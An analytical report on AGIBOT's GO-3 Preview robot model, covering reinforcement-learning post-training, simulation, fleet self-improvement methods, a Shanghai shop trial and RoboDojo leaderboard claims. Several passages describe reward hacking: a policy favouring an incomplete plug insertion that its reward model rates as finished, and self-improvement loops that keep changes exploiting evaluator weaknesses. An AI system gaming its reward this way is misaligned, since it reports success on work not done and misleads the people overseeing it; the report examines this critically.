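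In the formula above, suppose a push from this position usually gains 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.2. The tilted push lost 0.2, so its $A_t$ is −0.4 and its weight is about 0.14. A straight push that gained 0.3 would have a weight of about 1.65, twelve times as much, so the next policy will tilt the plug less often.

The intervention label matters because a success after an operator takes over isn't the robot's alone. Training should teach the robot to copy the operator's movements without crediting it for them. It also can't treat every takeover as proof of an error. The dataset has nearly twice as many interventions as errors, which may mean that operators often stepped in before anything had clearly gone wrong.

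Cables also show how a reward model can fail. The gripper hides much of the socket, and a plug that stops two millimetres short looks almost the same as one that has clicked in. If the reward model rates both as finished, reinforcement learning won't favor the full insertion, and the policy may settle on the short push because it's easier. Measured success would then rise even though the cables weren't connected. Checking whether the cable carries a signal would easily catch this error, but many tasks have no such check. The reward model also has to become more accurate as the policy improves. If a robot fails once in 1,000 attempts and the reward model misjudges 1% of them, it will make about ten errors for every real failure.

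### Genie Evolver and the simulated half

All of this can happen on real robots, in simulation or in both. Genie Evolver uses both, but AGIBOT hasn't published how it divides the work between them, or any figures for success rate, training time or cost. The 17.7% gain that 张 reports comes from data collected after deployment. 网易 says the field is shifting from more practice to cheaper practice, which would explain why AGIBOT wants simulation in the system. Simulation most likely comes first, since in April AGIBOT described a workflow for a related product, Genie Studio Agent, that validated a task in simulation before reinforcement learning in the real world.

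Genie Sim 3.0, AGIBOT's simulation platform, is the obvious candidate for the simulated half. AGIBOT says it works with RLinf, a software framework for reinforcement learning, and runs many simulations in parallel. It updates the physics 1,000 times a second, separately from the images, which helps it simulate contact. A plug moving at 10 centimetres a second travels 0.1 millimetres between updates. If the physics updated only 30 times a second, a typical camera's frame rate, the plug would travel more than 3 millimetres between updates and could pass through the edge of the socket.

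The simulator also supplies its own rewards. It tracks the plug's exact position, so it can distinguish a finished insertion from one that stops short without relying on an image. It can also produce new scenes from text or a picture in minutes. *Genie Sim 3.0* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned release of 5,140 simulated objects and more than 10,000 hours of synthetic data.

Simulators get some physics wrong. 新智元's *打穿谷歌Genie4！成立4个月的中国黑马亮出“真”物理世界模拟器* (2026), a promotional article about a rival simulator, gives the example of a water bottle that a gripper holds firmly in simulation but drops as soon as the real robot lifts it. Soft objects such as cloth and cables are especially hard to simulate. AGIBOT upgraded Genie Sim to handle them on 28 October, the day before it launched GO-3 Preview. 第一财经's *智元升级Genie Sim仿真平台，攻克柔性仿真行业难题* (2026) reports a 96.7% correlation between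 performance in simulation and on real robots, and says that results therefore carry over directly.

A high correlation between simulated and real success rates means that engineers can use the simulator to pick the best policy, but they still have to test it on a real robot to find out how good it is. For example, if three policies succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time in simulation, and 60%, 50% and 40% on the real robot, the correlation is 100% even though the simulator overstates every result by 30 percentage points.

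Robots can also practise in AGIBOT's Genie Envisioner 2.0, which replaces hand-built physics with a model that has learned to predict what happens. CnTechPost's *Agibot releases Genie Envisioner 2.0 to build interactive model worlds* (2026) reports that its built-in reward model lets reinforcement learning run without people. Practice then takes very little human labour, but it is harder to trust. If the model wrongly predicts that a tilted plug slides in and the reward model counts this as a success, nothing inside the loop will catch the mistake. AGIBOT hasn't said whether Genie Evolver uses Genie Envisioner 2.0.

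### Demonstrations, simulation or real practice

A buyer has to decide where to put the next month of effort. Demonstrations make sense while the policy hasn't yet learned the task. They take operators' time, and they are no longer worth it once most failures come from situations the operators never got into.

Simulation then offers practice at low cost, and AGIBOT has compared it with real data. AGIBOT's *genie sim*, the documentation for the platform, describes post-training the same base model, π0.5, on either 500 to 1,500 simulated recordings or 500 real ones. AGIBOT says the models trained on simulated data succeeded more often on real robots. Using the same base model makes the comparison fair, except that some of the simulated sets were up to three times as large. The result shows that a lot of cheap simulated data can beat a little expensive real data, but not that a simulated recording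 is worth as much as a real one.

Training in simulation alone probably won't make a task reliable enough for a production line. AGIBOT reported that GO-2, trained only on simulated data, succeeded in 82.9% of real-world tests. That is impressive for simulation-only training, but the model still failed about one test in six.

The rest has to come from real robots, where practice is slow and sometimes expensive. After every successful insertion, a person or machine has to pull the cable out again. 董 reports that Yao warned one failure can destroy parts or even a whole robot. Yao also described spreading reinforcement learning across a hundred robots, which gathers experience faster, but most customers can't do this. So it makes sense to save real practice for failures that simulation can't reproduce, such as those caused by a stiff cable or a worn socket.

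Whichever route the engineers take, the policy may lose some of its general skill, as it can in pre-training. Weeks of practice with cables can make it worse at picking up bottles, though mixing older tasks into the training limits the damage. The loss hardly matters on a line where the robot does one job all day, but it does matter in a shop, where the robot does several. The shop should test the robot on the same set of other tasks before and after post-training to see what has got worse.

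## How the robots learn after deployment

Sooner or later, a shop robot has to deal with a package, a shelf or a customer that neither the demonstrations nor the practice covered. AGIBOT says its robots learn from such cases while they work, either because Genie Master changes the procedure or because AGIBOT retrains the policy. The company calls the first route "Harness RSI" and the second "Policy RSI", according to 新智元's *全网200万人爆笑围观，6个机器人熬夜极限pk，4台卷王成功上岸* (2026), an enthusiastic account of a trial in a Shanghai shop. A harness is the software around a model, and RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.

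### Changing the procedure

When a G2 tries to hang a bag of sweets on a hook it can't see properly, the bag may miss. In older systems, according to 新智元, the planning software couldn't determine why a movement had failed. Genie Master, which calls the policy that moves the arm, gets that information through the Embodied Execution Protocol (EEP). EEP defines what the robot can do, how the planner guides it, what feedback comes back and how the job continues after an interruption. Genie Master can use this feedback to trace the failure to the blocked view and change its approach.

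At night a large model reviews the day's successes and failures and stores whatever looks reusable in long-term memory. In the hook case, it stored the advice to use the wrist camera first when a small target is hard to see. The next day a different robot, hanging up towels or earphones, can follow that advice without failing first.

*具身下半场怎么打？智元用一场发布会，给出了自己的答案* (齐, 2026) reports that the success rate in the hook case rose from 20% to over 80%, but doesn't give the number of attempts. It lists the gain among GO-3 Preview's achievements, whereas 新智元 attributes it to a note in Genie Master's memory. Anyone using the model without Genie Master may therefore not get the same gain.

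Other developers also store lessons outside the model. *ACE-Brain-0.5* (2026) describes a system that keeps maps, ways of recovering from failures and limits on tool use in an external store, which it updates after each attempt without retraining. This is quick and takes little computing, and an engineer can read the stored notes and delete bad ones. But a note can only help a robot make better use of movements that its policy can already produce. 东方财富网's *机器人便利店24小时“打工” 具身智能求解落地真实场景* (2026) reports that a retail chain tried a robot as its night-time shop assistant and gave up, partly because the robot kept dropping glass bottles wet with condensation. A note about wet bottles would help only if the policy could adjust the robot's grip finely enough; otherwise, someone would have to retrain the policy or change the gripper.

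Genie Master also divides the work when several robots share a shop. According to 界面新闻's *在便利店“打工”的机器人还要接受更多现实考验* (2026), a report from the same Shanghai shop, it does this based on how urgent each order is, what state each robot is in and how much room there is. If two tasks need the same spot at a shelf, it schedules them one after the other. If a robot breaks down, Genie Master looks for another with the right tools and free time, or calls in a person.

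### Retraining the policy across a fleet

In January 2026, nine months before GO-3 Preview, AGIBOT published a framework for retraining robots while they work. *SOP* (2026), short for Scalable Online Post-training, describes a fleet of robots that all run the same policy. The robots upload their attempts, along with any corrections by human operators, to a central computer. The computer trains the shared policy on this data and sends the new weights (the trained parameters of the network) back to every robot. The weights arrive within seconds or tens of seconds, but a robot switches to them only between attempts, so its behaviour doesn't change mid-movement.

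AgiBot's research site advertises significant improvements within hours. The paper reports tests of the framework on folding cloth, assembling boxes and restocking groceries. Success rates were often at least double those of the same training methods without SOP. Doubling the number of robots roughly halved the time needed to reach a given level of performance. The robots also folded laundry and assembled boxes for more than 36 hours without getting worse.

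Updating this quickly could easily crowd out older skills, because the newest recordings may all come from one busy task. SOP therefore gives every task the same share of the training, however many recordings it has produced. Within a task, it mixes new recordings with older demonstrations, and the share of new ones is

$$\omega_{\text{new}} = \frac{e^{\alpha\, l_{\text{new}}}}{e^{\alpha\, l_{\text{new}}} + e^{\,l_{\text{old}}}}$$

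Here $l_{\text{new}}$ and $l_{\text{old}}$ are the policy's recent average errors on the new and old recordings, and $\alpha$ is a number above 1 that increases the share of new ones. With invented errors of 0.4 and 0.2 and an $\alpha$ of 1.5, new recordings would make up 60% of the mix. If both errors were 0.2, they would make up 52%. The framework always keeps this share between 20% and 80%, so training always includes some of the old demonstrations.

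SOP still depends on people who watch the robots and correct them. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes in detail AGIBOT's next method, Collective Experience Learning (CEL), which uses the robots' own successes instead of corrections. Each attempt is labeled a success or a failure. When an attempt fails, the system takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from shortly before the end. It searches the whole fleet's successful attempts for the ten that contain the most similar moment, then trains the policy more often on what the robots did there, including the second before and the second after. The system uses failed attempts only to find where the policy needs more practice and never trains it to copy them.

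The system keeps a weight $w_i$ for each short sequence of successful actions, and the larger the weight, the more often the sequence turns up in training. After every failure that finds a match, the weight becomes

$$w_i \leftarrow \rho\, w_i + m_i$$

where $m_i$ is the fraction of the sequence that lies inside the retrieved moments. With the paper's preferred $\rho$ of 0.88, a sequence that no further failure points to loses half its weight after five or six updates, so training moves on as the robots' problems change. In a test with 16 robots packing phones, the full method reached a success rate of 86.7%. Without the search for similar moments it reached only 64.2%.

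The largest run used 96 G2 robots and raised success at packing phones from 79.2% to 98.3%. The other four tasks used smaller fleets, and average success across all five rose from 81.0% to 97.3%. These results are convincing because AGIBOT tested each policy 120 times on two robots that weren't used in the training. More robots generally helped, but with only eight, the policies for packing phones and assembling a stool ended up worse than they had started. This may be because eight robots don't produce enough varied successes to learn from.

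The method still needs people to judge every attempt and reset the scene afterwards. The big run lasted just under seven hours, excluding the lunch break, and each robot finished an attempt about every four minutes, so by a rough calculation operators did this nearly 10,000 times. In a shop, customers won't put the goods back for the robot, and a reward model or some other check has to replace the operator's judgement.

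齐 reports a larger gain for CEL, from around 50% to 98% with a hundred robots. The 50% figure may refer to a stage before operators had corrected the policy. The 96-robot run started at 79.2%, and only the improvement beyond that came from the robots' own experience. That run used π0, a model from Physical Intelligence, so the study supports AGIBOT's learning method but doesn't show how well GO-3 Preview would learn with it.

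AGIBOT has given one figure for improvement from deployment data at its own sites. 张 reports that on some of the harder tasks, continued improvement after deployment brought a gain of 17.7% over supervised fine-tuning alone. 张 doesn't say whether this is a gain in percentage points or a relative gain. Starting from a success rate of 60%, for example, the first would give 77.7% and the second 70.6%. AGIBOT also hasn't said which tasks count as hard or how many attempts it made. It's unclear, too, whether the two policies had the same amount of training data. If the deployed policy had more, part of the gain would come from the extra data, and AGIBOT might have achieved that part by recording more demonstrations.

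| | Genie Master changes the procedure | AGIBOT retrains the policy |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Stored notes and the workflow | The network's weights |
| When a robot gets the change | During the task, or after the nightly summary | Seconds to tens of seconds after an update in SOP |
| Known work for people | None disclosed | Corrections in SOP; labels and resets in CEL |
| How to undo it | Delete the note | Load the earlier weights |

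It is unclear who approves changes in either route. IT之家's *智元发布具身Agent框架Genie Master* (2026) reports that the robots locate the cause of a failure, adjust their strategy and store the experience with "no human in the loop". That makes the system cheap to run, but a shop owner may want someone to check a new rule before six robots follow it. *ETA* (2026) proposes a compromise for agents of this kind: the system must validate each new memory or skill before it can affect what the robot does. AGIBOT hasn't described such a step in Genie Master.

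### The first days in the Shanghai shop

In the Shanghai convenience shop, a G2 with Genie Master packed hot food, fetched goods and restocked shelves. According to 张, it completed 28.6% of its workflows on the first day and 85.7% from the fifth day on.

These percentages are 2/7 and 6/7, rounded. If the robot made fewer than about 180 attempts a day, the number of attempts must have been a multiple of seven to produce both figures. The robot may have made seven attempts a day, or AGIBOT may have tested seven workflows once each. The number could also have been larger, such as 14 or 70.

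The number of attempts determines how much the figures tell us. The Wilson interval, a standard way of working out the range of true success rates that fit a result, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the measured success rate, $n$ the number of attempts and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

| Attempts per day | First day, 28.6% | Later day, 85.7% |
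|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8–64% | 49–97% |
| 70 | 19–40% | 76–92% |

With seven attempts, the two ranges overlap, and a robot that hadn't improved would still show a rise this large about one time in twenty. With 70 attempts, chance would not plausibly explain the rise. Several later days at 6/7 would also strengthen the case, because 18 successes in 21 attempts, for example, are much harder to attribute to luck than 6 in 7. AGIBOT hasn't published the number of attempts, which is worth asking for before relying on the result.

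Even if the rise is real, learning is only one possible cause. Performance on the first day in a new shop is likely to suffer from ordinary problems, such as a badly placed shelf or a fault in the ordering software. Ren Guanghui of AGIBOT told reporters that, early on, some orders in the shop didn't go through, order statuses didn't update and robots got in each other's way, according to 东方财富网. Engineers can fix such problems quickly, and success would then rise even if the robots had learned nothing. Technicians also changed one robot's routine themselves. They told viewers of a later livestream from the shop that they had given a G2 a scheduled patrol because it was slacking, according to 新智元.

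AGIBOT could separate these causes by keeping one robot on its first-day notes and weights and dividing the orders at random between it and a robot that learns. Easier days and better ordering software would help both robots, so any gap between them would have to come from the learning. With only one robot, the engineers could reload the first-day version in the second week and see whether success drops. They would also need a dated list of everything they had changed by hand. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) recommends similar controls, including frozen copies of what the system has learned, repeated runs and test tasks that the system has never used to choose its own improvements.

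### The 24-hour livestream

AGIBOT had announced a longer test for 2 and 3 November, with six G2 robots and four shifts, in a programme published in 紫牛新闻's *智元“ AI WAVE”定档10月22日* (2026). The test ran as planned, from 10 a.m. to 10 a.m. the next day. In *机器人便利店24小时营业，在真实场景中学习成长*, 孙 and 游 (2026) confirm that the shop was open for normal business and attribute the count of 1,730 completed tasks to the company. 界面新闻 reports that the robots ran on GO-3 Preview and that Genie Master handled scheduling.

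| Task | Number completed |
|---|---|
| Greeting customers | 683 |
| Fetching and delivering goods | 369 |
| Restocking and shelf inspection | 277 |
| Making coffee | 147 |
| Cleaning tables | 128 |
| Serving breakfast | 126 |

Greeting customers made up 39% of the total and hardly tests a manipulation policy. The other five robots completed 1,047 tasks between them, an average of one every seven minutes per robot. A coffee robot is idle when nobody orders coffee, so this rate doesn't measure how fast the robots work. A 界面新闻 reporter in the shop found them clearly slower than experienced staff and less able to deal with unusual situations.

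Visitors tried hard to make the robots' work difficult. *会吐槽“工作好难”还会调侃回应刁难*, 徐's (2026) report on the first day for 紫牛新闻, describes guests who asked for sugar-free cola from a shelf that also held the nearly identical sugared kind, mixed up a whole rack of chewing gum and stood in the robots' way. The robots checked the cola by sight, sorted the gum back into its places and drove around the people. The robots also made mistakes. One dropped a piece of cake because its grip was wrong, then adjusted the gripper and tried again. Another threw away a customer's food while clearing a table.

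The livestream shows that six robots could keep a range of shop services going for a day, which is much more than a short demonstration shows. It is much weaker evidence of reliability, because AGIBOT counted completed tasks but not failures or human takeovers. AGIBOT also announced that four of the six robots had passed their probation, but that result combines hours on duty, number of services and customer ratings, so it doesn't show how often the robots failed or a human took over.

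It was also a poor test of learning, because a system that summarises its experience at night does so only once in 24 hours. To show that the robots improved, AGIBOT would have had to set the same tasks at the beginning and the end and compare the results.

### What "Physical RSI" means

AGIBOT calls what happened in the shop "Physical RSI", and IT之家 repeats the company's claim to be the first to demonstrate this in a real business. In AI research, recursive self-improvement (RSI) means a system gets better at making itself better, so each round of improvement can be larger or faster than the one before.

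*Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, draws the line clearly. Let $A_k$ be the robot's whole system after $k$ rounds, $\xi_k$ the experience from the latest round and $\Phi_k$ the process that turns experience into improvements. Then

$$A_{k+1} = \Phi_k(A_k, \xi_k)$$

is self-improvement. It becomes recursive in the strict sense only when the change also reaches $\Phi_k$. The survey finds that most of the work it reviews achieves self-improvement and that few systems make the recursive step.

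By this definition, AGIBOT's system, as publicly described, qualifies as self-improvement. A note about the wrist camera changes how a robot finds a hook, and new weights change how it moves its arm. Neither changes how the system writes notes or trains weights, and people designed both of those methods. 东方财富网 explains Physical RSI more loosely, as a robot's ability to learn from its failures at work without people watching or steering it. That ability would be valuable, but a robot that gets better at its job this way doesn't necessarily get better at learning.

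Some cases are borderline. Genie Master might store a note about how to diagnose failures, which would then improve its later diagnoses. A better policy also succeeds more often, which gives a method like CEL more successes to train on. AGIBOT could test for a recursive effect by giving an unfamiliar task to a robot with a month of experience and to a new one. The experienced robot will probably start out better, but needing fewer attempts to raise its success rate from 50% to 80% would be better evidence of a recursive effect. The shop figures don't suggest one, since the success rate rose for a few days and then levelled off, as it does in ordinary learning.

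### How learning at work goes wrong

The cleaning robot that threw away a customer's lunch shows how success can be misjudged. According to 新智元, the robot kept going until it judged that no rubbish was left on the table, so it had succeeded by its own standard. If the nightly summary records the attempt as a success, the robot's memory now contains an example in which clearing a table includes throwing away food. Retraining on the recording would make the same movement more likely.

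*What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, which draws on 123 rounds of automatic skill discovery, explains how such errors can build on one another. Each change the evaluator approves becomes part of the conditions for the next round, even if the change works only by exploiting a weakness in the evaluator. A person could catch this early by checking a random sample of the supposed successes every week, as long as they look at what happened on the table and not just at the robot's report.

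The system can also learn a wrong rule from a correct observation. The advice to use the wrist camera helps when something blocks the view from the head, but a large bag in the gripper may block the wrist camera instead. Because the robots share what they learn, a mistaken rule can reach every shop as quickly as a good one. A safer design would store each rule with the conditions in which it worked, and drop the rule if results got worse.

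The robot can also get worse at old skills, as in post-training, and SOP's balanced mix protects only the tasks on its list. For example, if a shop sells umbrellas only when it rains and hanging them up isn't on the list, the robot might lose that skill months before anyone notices.

The hardest problem for a customer is that a robot's behaviour can change after the acceptance test. The customer tests one combination of weights and notes, but with updates as fast as SOP's, the robot could be running another within the hour. Such changes can affect safety as well as quality. 界面新闻 points out that the site's customers walk into the robots' working area and children may touch the robots. If a robot starts reaching slightly faster, that could be dangerous in a crowded aisle even if it is harmless in an empty one. The contract should say which changes require a new test. Until a new version passes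 that test, the site can run it on one robot and keep the old version ready on the rest.

### What a site should log

Ren told 界面新闻 what results AGIBOT hopes to show over the next year or two. With the same tasks and standards, acceptable output should rise, while retries, human takeovers and recoveries should take less time. A change of goods, layout or shop should require less new data and engineering. Independent tests should confirm that the robot improves after deployment without losing its old abilities, and costs should fall over long periods that cover different shifts and crowds. These are good criteria, and a customer can check most of them with a fairly simple log.

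| Measure | What to record | What would distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Tasks finished without help, out of all tasks started | Leaving out cancelled tasks, or counting rescued ones |
| Cycle time | Time from order to finished task, with retries | Timing only the smooth attempts |
| Time between failures | Working hours between stops that need outside help | Counting hours when the robot was idle |
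| Human interventions | Number and minutes, on site and remote | Leaving out remote operators |
| Version | Weights and notes in use for each task | Updates that leave no record |

Measuring the time between failures takes longer than people tend to expect. If failures come at random, 24 hours without one is only enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that a robot averages at least eight hours between failures. Fleet figures can also make individual robots seem less reliable than they are. In the CEL study with 96 robots, a fault interrupted one of them every 22 minutes, or about once per 35 hours of operation for each robot. That figure covers technical faults, such as lost connections and low batteries, but not task failures such as a dropped cake.

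AGIBOT wants to combine several of these measures into a single number called Worken. 温 (2026), in *机器人也有“考核标准”了 智元发布首个“工时KPI”Worken*, gives the formula that Peng Zhihui presented:

$$\text{Worken} = \text{active robots} \times \text{autonomous hours} \times \text{efficiency ratio}$$

Robots that are broken, offline or under maintenance don't count as active, and time under remote control doesn't count as autonomous. The efficiency ratio is 1 if a robot produces as much acceptable work per hour as a standard human worker. Six robots working on their own for 24 hours at half that pace would produce 6 × 24 × 0.5 = 72 Worken, as much as nine people each working one eight-hour shift.

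This is a much better measure than the number of robots shipped, and excluding remote control removes a common way to inflate the figures. But it doesn't subtract the work people do for the robots. If an operator has to steer each of the six robots for two hours, Worken falls only from 72 to 66, even though people have spent 12 hours helping. AGIBOT reports support staff separately, and a buyer needs that figure as well as Worken. According to Qi, one person now looks after ten robots, up from one at the beginning, and the company is aiming for thirty.

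The efficiency ratio is the easiest part to dispute. O’Shei (2026) argues in *Measuring robot fleets by autonomous hours over shipments* that it depends heavily on how narrowly the task is defined, because human workers adapt to odd packaging and badly placed bins without reconfiguration. A G2 might match a person at handing over drinks but fall far behind at running a shop. For a task like greeting people, it isn't clear what a standard worker's output would be. AGIBOT calls Worken a proposed framework, so the definition may still change. It would need to be settled before customers pay by the Worken, as Peng suggested they will, and someone other than the seller should count them.

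Averages can also mislead. If one robot works 20 hours at a ratio of 1 and another works 4 hours at 0.2, together they produce 20.8 Worken. Multiplying the number of robots by their average hours and average ratio (2 × 12 × 0.6) gives only 14.4. A site should calculate Worken for each robot and task, then add the results.

### The factory record

AGIBOT's longest records of steady work come from factories, where the efficiency ratio is easier to measure. 齐 reports that G2 robots at Longcheer performed 64,828 operations during a six-day livestream and took 22.5 seconds per item, about as long as a human worker. Gasgoo's *AgiBot's 15,000th Embodied Robot Officially Rolls Off Production Line* (2026) describes a tablet plant in Nanchang where stress tests began in December 2025 and eight G2 robots covered the whole quality inspection section by May. AGIBOT robots have also worked on a battery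 line at the carmaker SAIC-GM since March.

All of these lines started months before AGIBOT presented GO-3 Preview, so they show what the company's robots could do with earlier software. AGIBOT may since have installed the new model on some of these lines. If so, the logs from the weeks before and after would allow an unusually clean comparison, because the line and the tablets would be the same.

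## How to read the RoboDojo result

The three benchmarks can show how GO-3 Preview compares with other companies' models, but the shop and factory records can't, because they cover only AGIBOT's own robots. 网易 singles out RoboDojo, reporting that GO-3 Preview beat GPT-6 Astra and other general-purpose models on it. AGIBOT announced on 29 October that it had placed first on RoboDojo, but in a snapshot of the leaderboard from the next day, its entry is second, behind a system called Q0-Preview.

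### What the robots have to do

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a simulated robot on 42 tabletop tasks, divided into five groups that the researchers call dimensions. The robot has two ARX X5 arms, 60 centimetres apart, and three cameras.

| Dimension | Tasks | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 12 | Doing a familiar task in an unfamiliar scene | The same task on a cluttered table in different light |
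| Precision | 8 | Small, accurate movements | Inserting tubes into narrow holes |
| Long-horizon | 8 | Many steps that depend on each other | Sorting objects, passing some from one arm to the other |
| Memory | 6 | Acting on something no longer in view | Picking the object that matches one that has left on a conveyor |
| Open | 8 | Following an instruction without demonstrations of the task | Picking up an object that no training task asked for |

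A model tries each of the 42 tasks 50 times, for a total of 2,100 attempts. For most models in the first ranking, the researchers repeated these attempts with three random seeds, which are numbers that fix the random choices in training or testing.

Half of the attempts in the generalization tasks take place in a standard scene, and the other half in randomized scenes with new backgrounds, lighting and objects and up to 25 pieces of clutter. Nearly every policy in the July ranking scored far lower in the randomized scenes. The leader, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, scored 21.98 in standard scenes and 1.57 in randomized ones, and AGIBOT's GO-1 fell from 3.16 to 0.01. A shop looks more like the randomized scenes, so buyers would benefit if AGIBOT published GO-3's scores for each half separately.

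An attempt ends when the robot succeeds or reaches a step limit. For most tasks, the organizers set the limit 20% above the length that covers 90% of the demonstrations. The limit counts steps of simulated movement, so apparently a model isn't penalized for taking a minute to compute between movements.

Entrants get 3,500 training demonstrations, totaling 20.66 hours. These consist of 100 for each of the 34 tasks outside the open group and 100 recordings of simple pick-and-place movements in messy scenes. The open tasks have no demonstrations, although the skills they require, such as grasping, appear in the other demonstrations. For a policy trained on this data, only the open tasks come close to a strict zero-shot test.

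### How five results become one

The overall success rate is the plain average of the five dimensions. For the July leader, with the dimensions in the same order as in the table, it works out as

$$\frac{8.39 + 8.00 + 14.92 + 12.11 + 0.58}{5} = 8.80\%$$

Memory has 6 tasks and generalization has 12, so one memory task counts as much as two generalization tasks in the official average. This made little difference in July, when weighting all 42 tasks equally would have given the leader 8.60%. It matters more for a system whose results vary widely between categories. The entry HexaShell-Preview completed 81% of its attempts at memory tasks but only about a third of those at generalization, precision and long-horizon tasks. Its official average is 46.85%, but weighting all tasks equally would give about 44%.

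The leaderboard ranks entries by score, but a buyer will usually care more about the success rate, since a person has to complete any order the robot leaves half-finished.

Chen and colleagues also tested three expert human operators, who averaged 76.03%. The operators saw the simulated table through VR headsets and steered the same two arms under the same step limits. Each had more than 1,000 hours of practice and had helped build the training data. They completed only 64% of the precision attempts, probably because it's hard to push a tube into a hole without feeling it. A model that scores above 76% is therefore better than a skilled remote operator in this simulator, but that is a lower bar than being better than a shop assistant using their own hands.

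### Where GO-3 stood on the board

*HexaShell* (2026) lists the top three entries by average score on 30 October, excluding its own: Q0-Preview, GO-3 Nano Preview and PyRUA-Lean. AGIBOT launched its model as GO-3 Preview, without "Nano" in the name. "Nano" suggests a small version, and a buyer should ask whether it is the version AGIBOT will release.

GO-3 Nano Preview is entered in RoboDojo's separate track for agents, which are general-purpose AI models that look at the scene, decide what to do and command the robot. Some agents command the arms directly, while others leave the movements to a learned policy. GO-3 Nano Preview is an agent that directs a world-action model. Its result measures the two working together, just as the Shanghai shop result measures a robot working with Genie Master, and doesn't show how well the world-action model would do alone.

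*PyRUA-REAL* (2026) reproduces a snapshot of the RoboDojo leaderboard from 24 October. PyRUA-Lean leads with a score of 55.26 and a success rate of 50.35%, and neither GO-3 nor Q0-Preview is listed. If PyRUA-Lean's entry stayed the same until 30 October, GO-3 scored at least 55.26. The better agents in the snapshot have success rates five to seven points below their scores, so GO-3 probably succeeded in at least 48% of its attempts.

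The upper limit comes from *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026), in which Apple researchers compared their own system with the top entries in simulation on 6 November. They found Q0-Preview strongest, with a success rate of 68.9%, so GO-3's rate was most likely between 48% and 69%. That range is wide, and GO-3's results for the five dimensions matter at least as much as its total. Launch reports tend to repeat the rank, so GO-3's row on the leaderboard is a better source for those results, which are worth recording with the date.

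AGIBOT's claim to first place could still be true. GO-3 joined the leaderboard between 24 and 30 October, and it may have led for a few days before Q0-Preview passed it. Or AGIBOT may have meant first among agents that direct a learned policy. GO-3 was well ahead of the other two such entries that *HexaShell* names, WorldScape-R2 SI and PhysicalRSI, which scored 46.58 and 36.27 on 24 October. (PhysicalRSI is a separate entry, although AGIBOT uses the same term for what happened in the shop.) It is less likely that AGIBOT confused score with success rate, since Q0-Preview was ahead on score on 30 October and on success rate a week later.

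Under either explanation, GO-3 is now third at best, unless AGIBOT has entered a better version since. PyRUA-REAL, a system that learns through its own exploration, reached a success rate of 84.42% and a score of 88.53 in an official evaluation published in November. The results for the five dimensions in its paper average 85.52%, about a point above the stated success rate, so there may be a misprint. PyRUA-REAL's lead over Q0-Preview is far larger than that discrepancy.

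### From 9% to 84% in five months

| Date in 2026 | Entry | Kind | Success rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July | GO-1 | Policy | 0.53% | 0.99 |
| 3 July | Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | Policy | 8.80% | 13.07 |
| 4 August | G0.5 | Policy | 14.88% | 20.23 |
| Late August | DM0.5 | Policy | 19.34% | 24.90 |
| 24 October | PyRUA-Lean | Agent | 50.35% | 55.26 |
| 6 November | Q0-Preview | Probably an agent | 68.9% | – |
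| November | PyRUA-REAL | Agent | 84.42% | 88.53 |
| Reference | Human operators | – | 76.03% | 80.42 |

The August figures come from *XPolicyLab* (2026), which describes the software that connects policies to the benchmark, and from the Liangjiang New Area Government's *Liangjiang company tops RoboDojo benchmark for embodied AI* (2026).

GO-1 ranked 21st of the 30 policies in July. That rank is a poor guide to GO-3, because several companies improved a lot with their next model. Dexmal's DM0 had a success rate of 0.05% in July, and its successor DM0.5 took first place less than two months later. Xiaomi went from 4.18% to 13.93% in a month. The GO-1 and GO-3 entries were also set up differently. The organizers trained GO-1 on the official demonstrations and tested it without an agent, so the difference between the two results doesn't measure progress in AGIBOT's base model.

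Between July and late August, the policies gained about 10 points. The much larger gains after that came from agents. Compared with the July leader, PyRUA-Lean gained 41.55 points, which divide as follows:

| Dimension | July leader | PyRUA-Lean | Points added to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.58% | 58.25% | 11.5 |
| Memory | 12.11% | 68.33% | 11.2 |
| Generalization | 8.39% | 43.17% | 7.0 |
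| Precision | 8.00% | 38.25% | 6.1 |
| Long-horizon | 14.92% | 43.75% | 5.8 |

More than half of the gain comes from the open and memory tasks, where understanding an instruction or remembering an object matters most. General-purpose models were good at both before anyone connected them to a robot. Learned policies remain very weak at the open tasks. *A Glimpse of Training VLMs as Foundation Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that, in 400 attempts each in November, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded once, and DM0.5 and the world-action model DreamZero never succeeded.

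Agents also help when a robot drops or misaligns a key in a precision task. Chen and colleagues saw many policies carry on with the insertion anyway. An agent that checks the images between movements can detect the problem and pick up the key again.

### What else raised the results

A model's RoboDojo score depends heavily on the software that connects it to the robot. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) presents PyRUA-Lean, which runs on GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra's own entry succeeded 22.48% of the time, less than half PyRUA-Lean's rate. 网易 reports that GO-3 beat GPT-6 Astra on this board, but GO-3 may have beaten only one way of connecting that model to the robot.

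Allowing more commands and providing a demonstration can also raise success rates. *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (2026) describes RoboDawn, a system that succeeded in 23.7% of attempts with up to 60 commands and 35.7% with up to 240. With one demonstration and up to 240 commands, it succeeded in 47.2%.

Practicing the tasks beforehand has an even stronger effect. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), an agent explored seven RoboDojo tasks in advance, with the scoring rules and a picture of each finished task. It then averaged 78.3 on new layouts, compared with 24.9 for VPP2, the strongest learned policy on the leaderboard. The agent also had depth images, which aren't part of the standard observation, so practice doesn't account for the whole difference.

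On 9 October, the Chinese company RobotEra announced that its VPP2 had taken first place "without additional data or agent RSI" (ROBOTERA, 2026). The phrase distinguishes VPP2 from agents that improve themselves through practice. The safer reading is that VPP2 came first among the entries that did without such help, not that it beat every entry. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* notes that the leaderboard lists PhysicalRSI among the agents and doesn't rank it, so a policy could hold first place while an agent had a better result.

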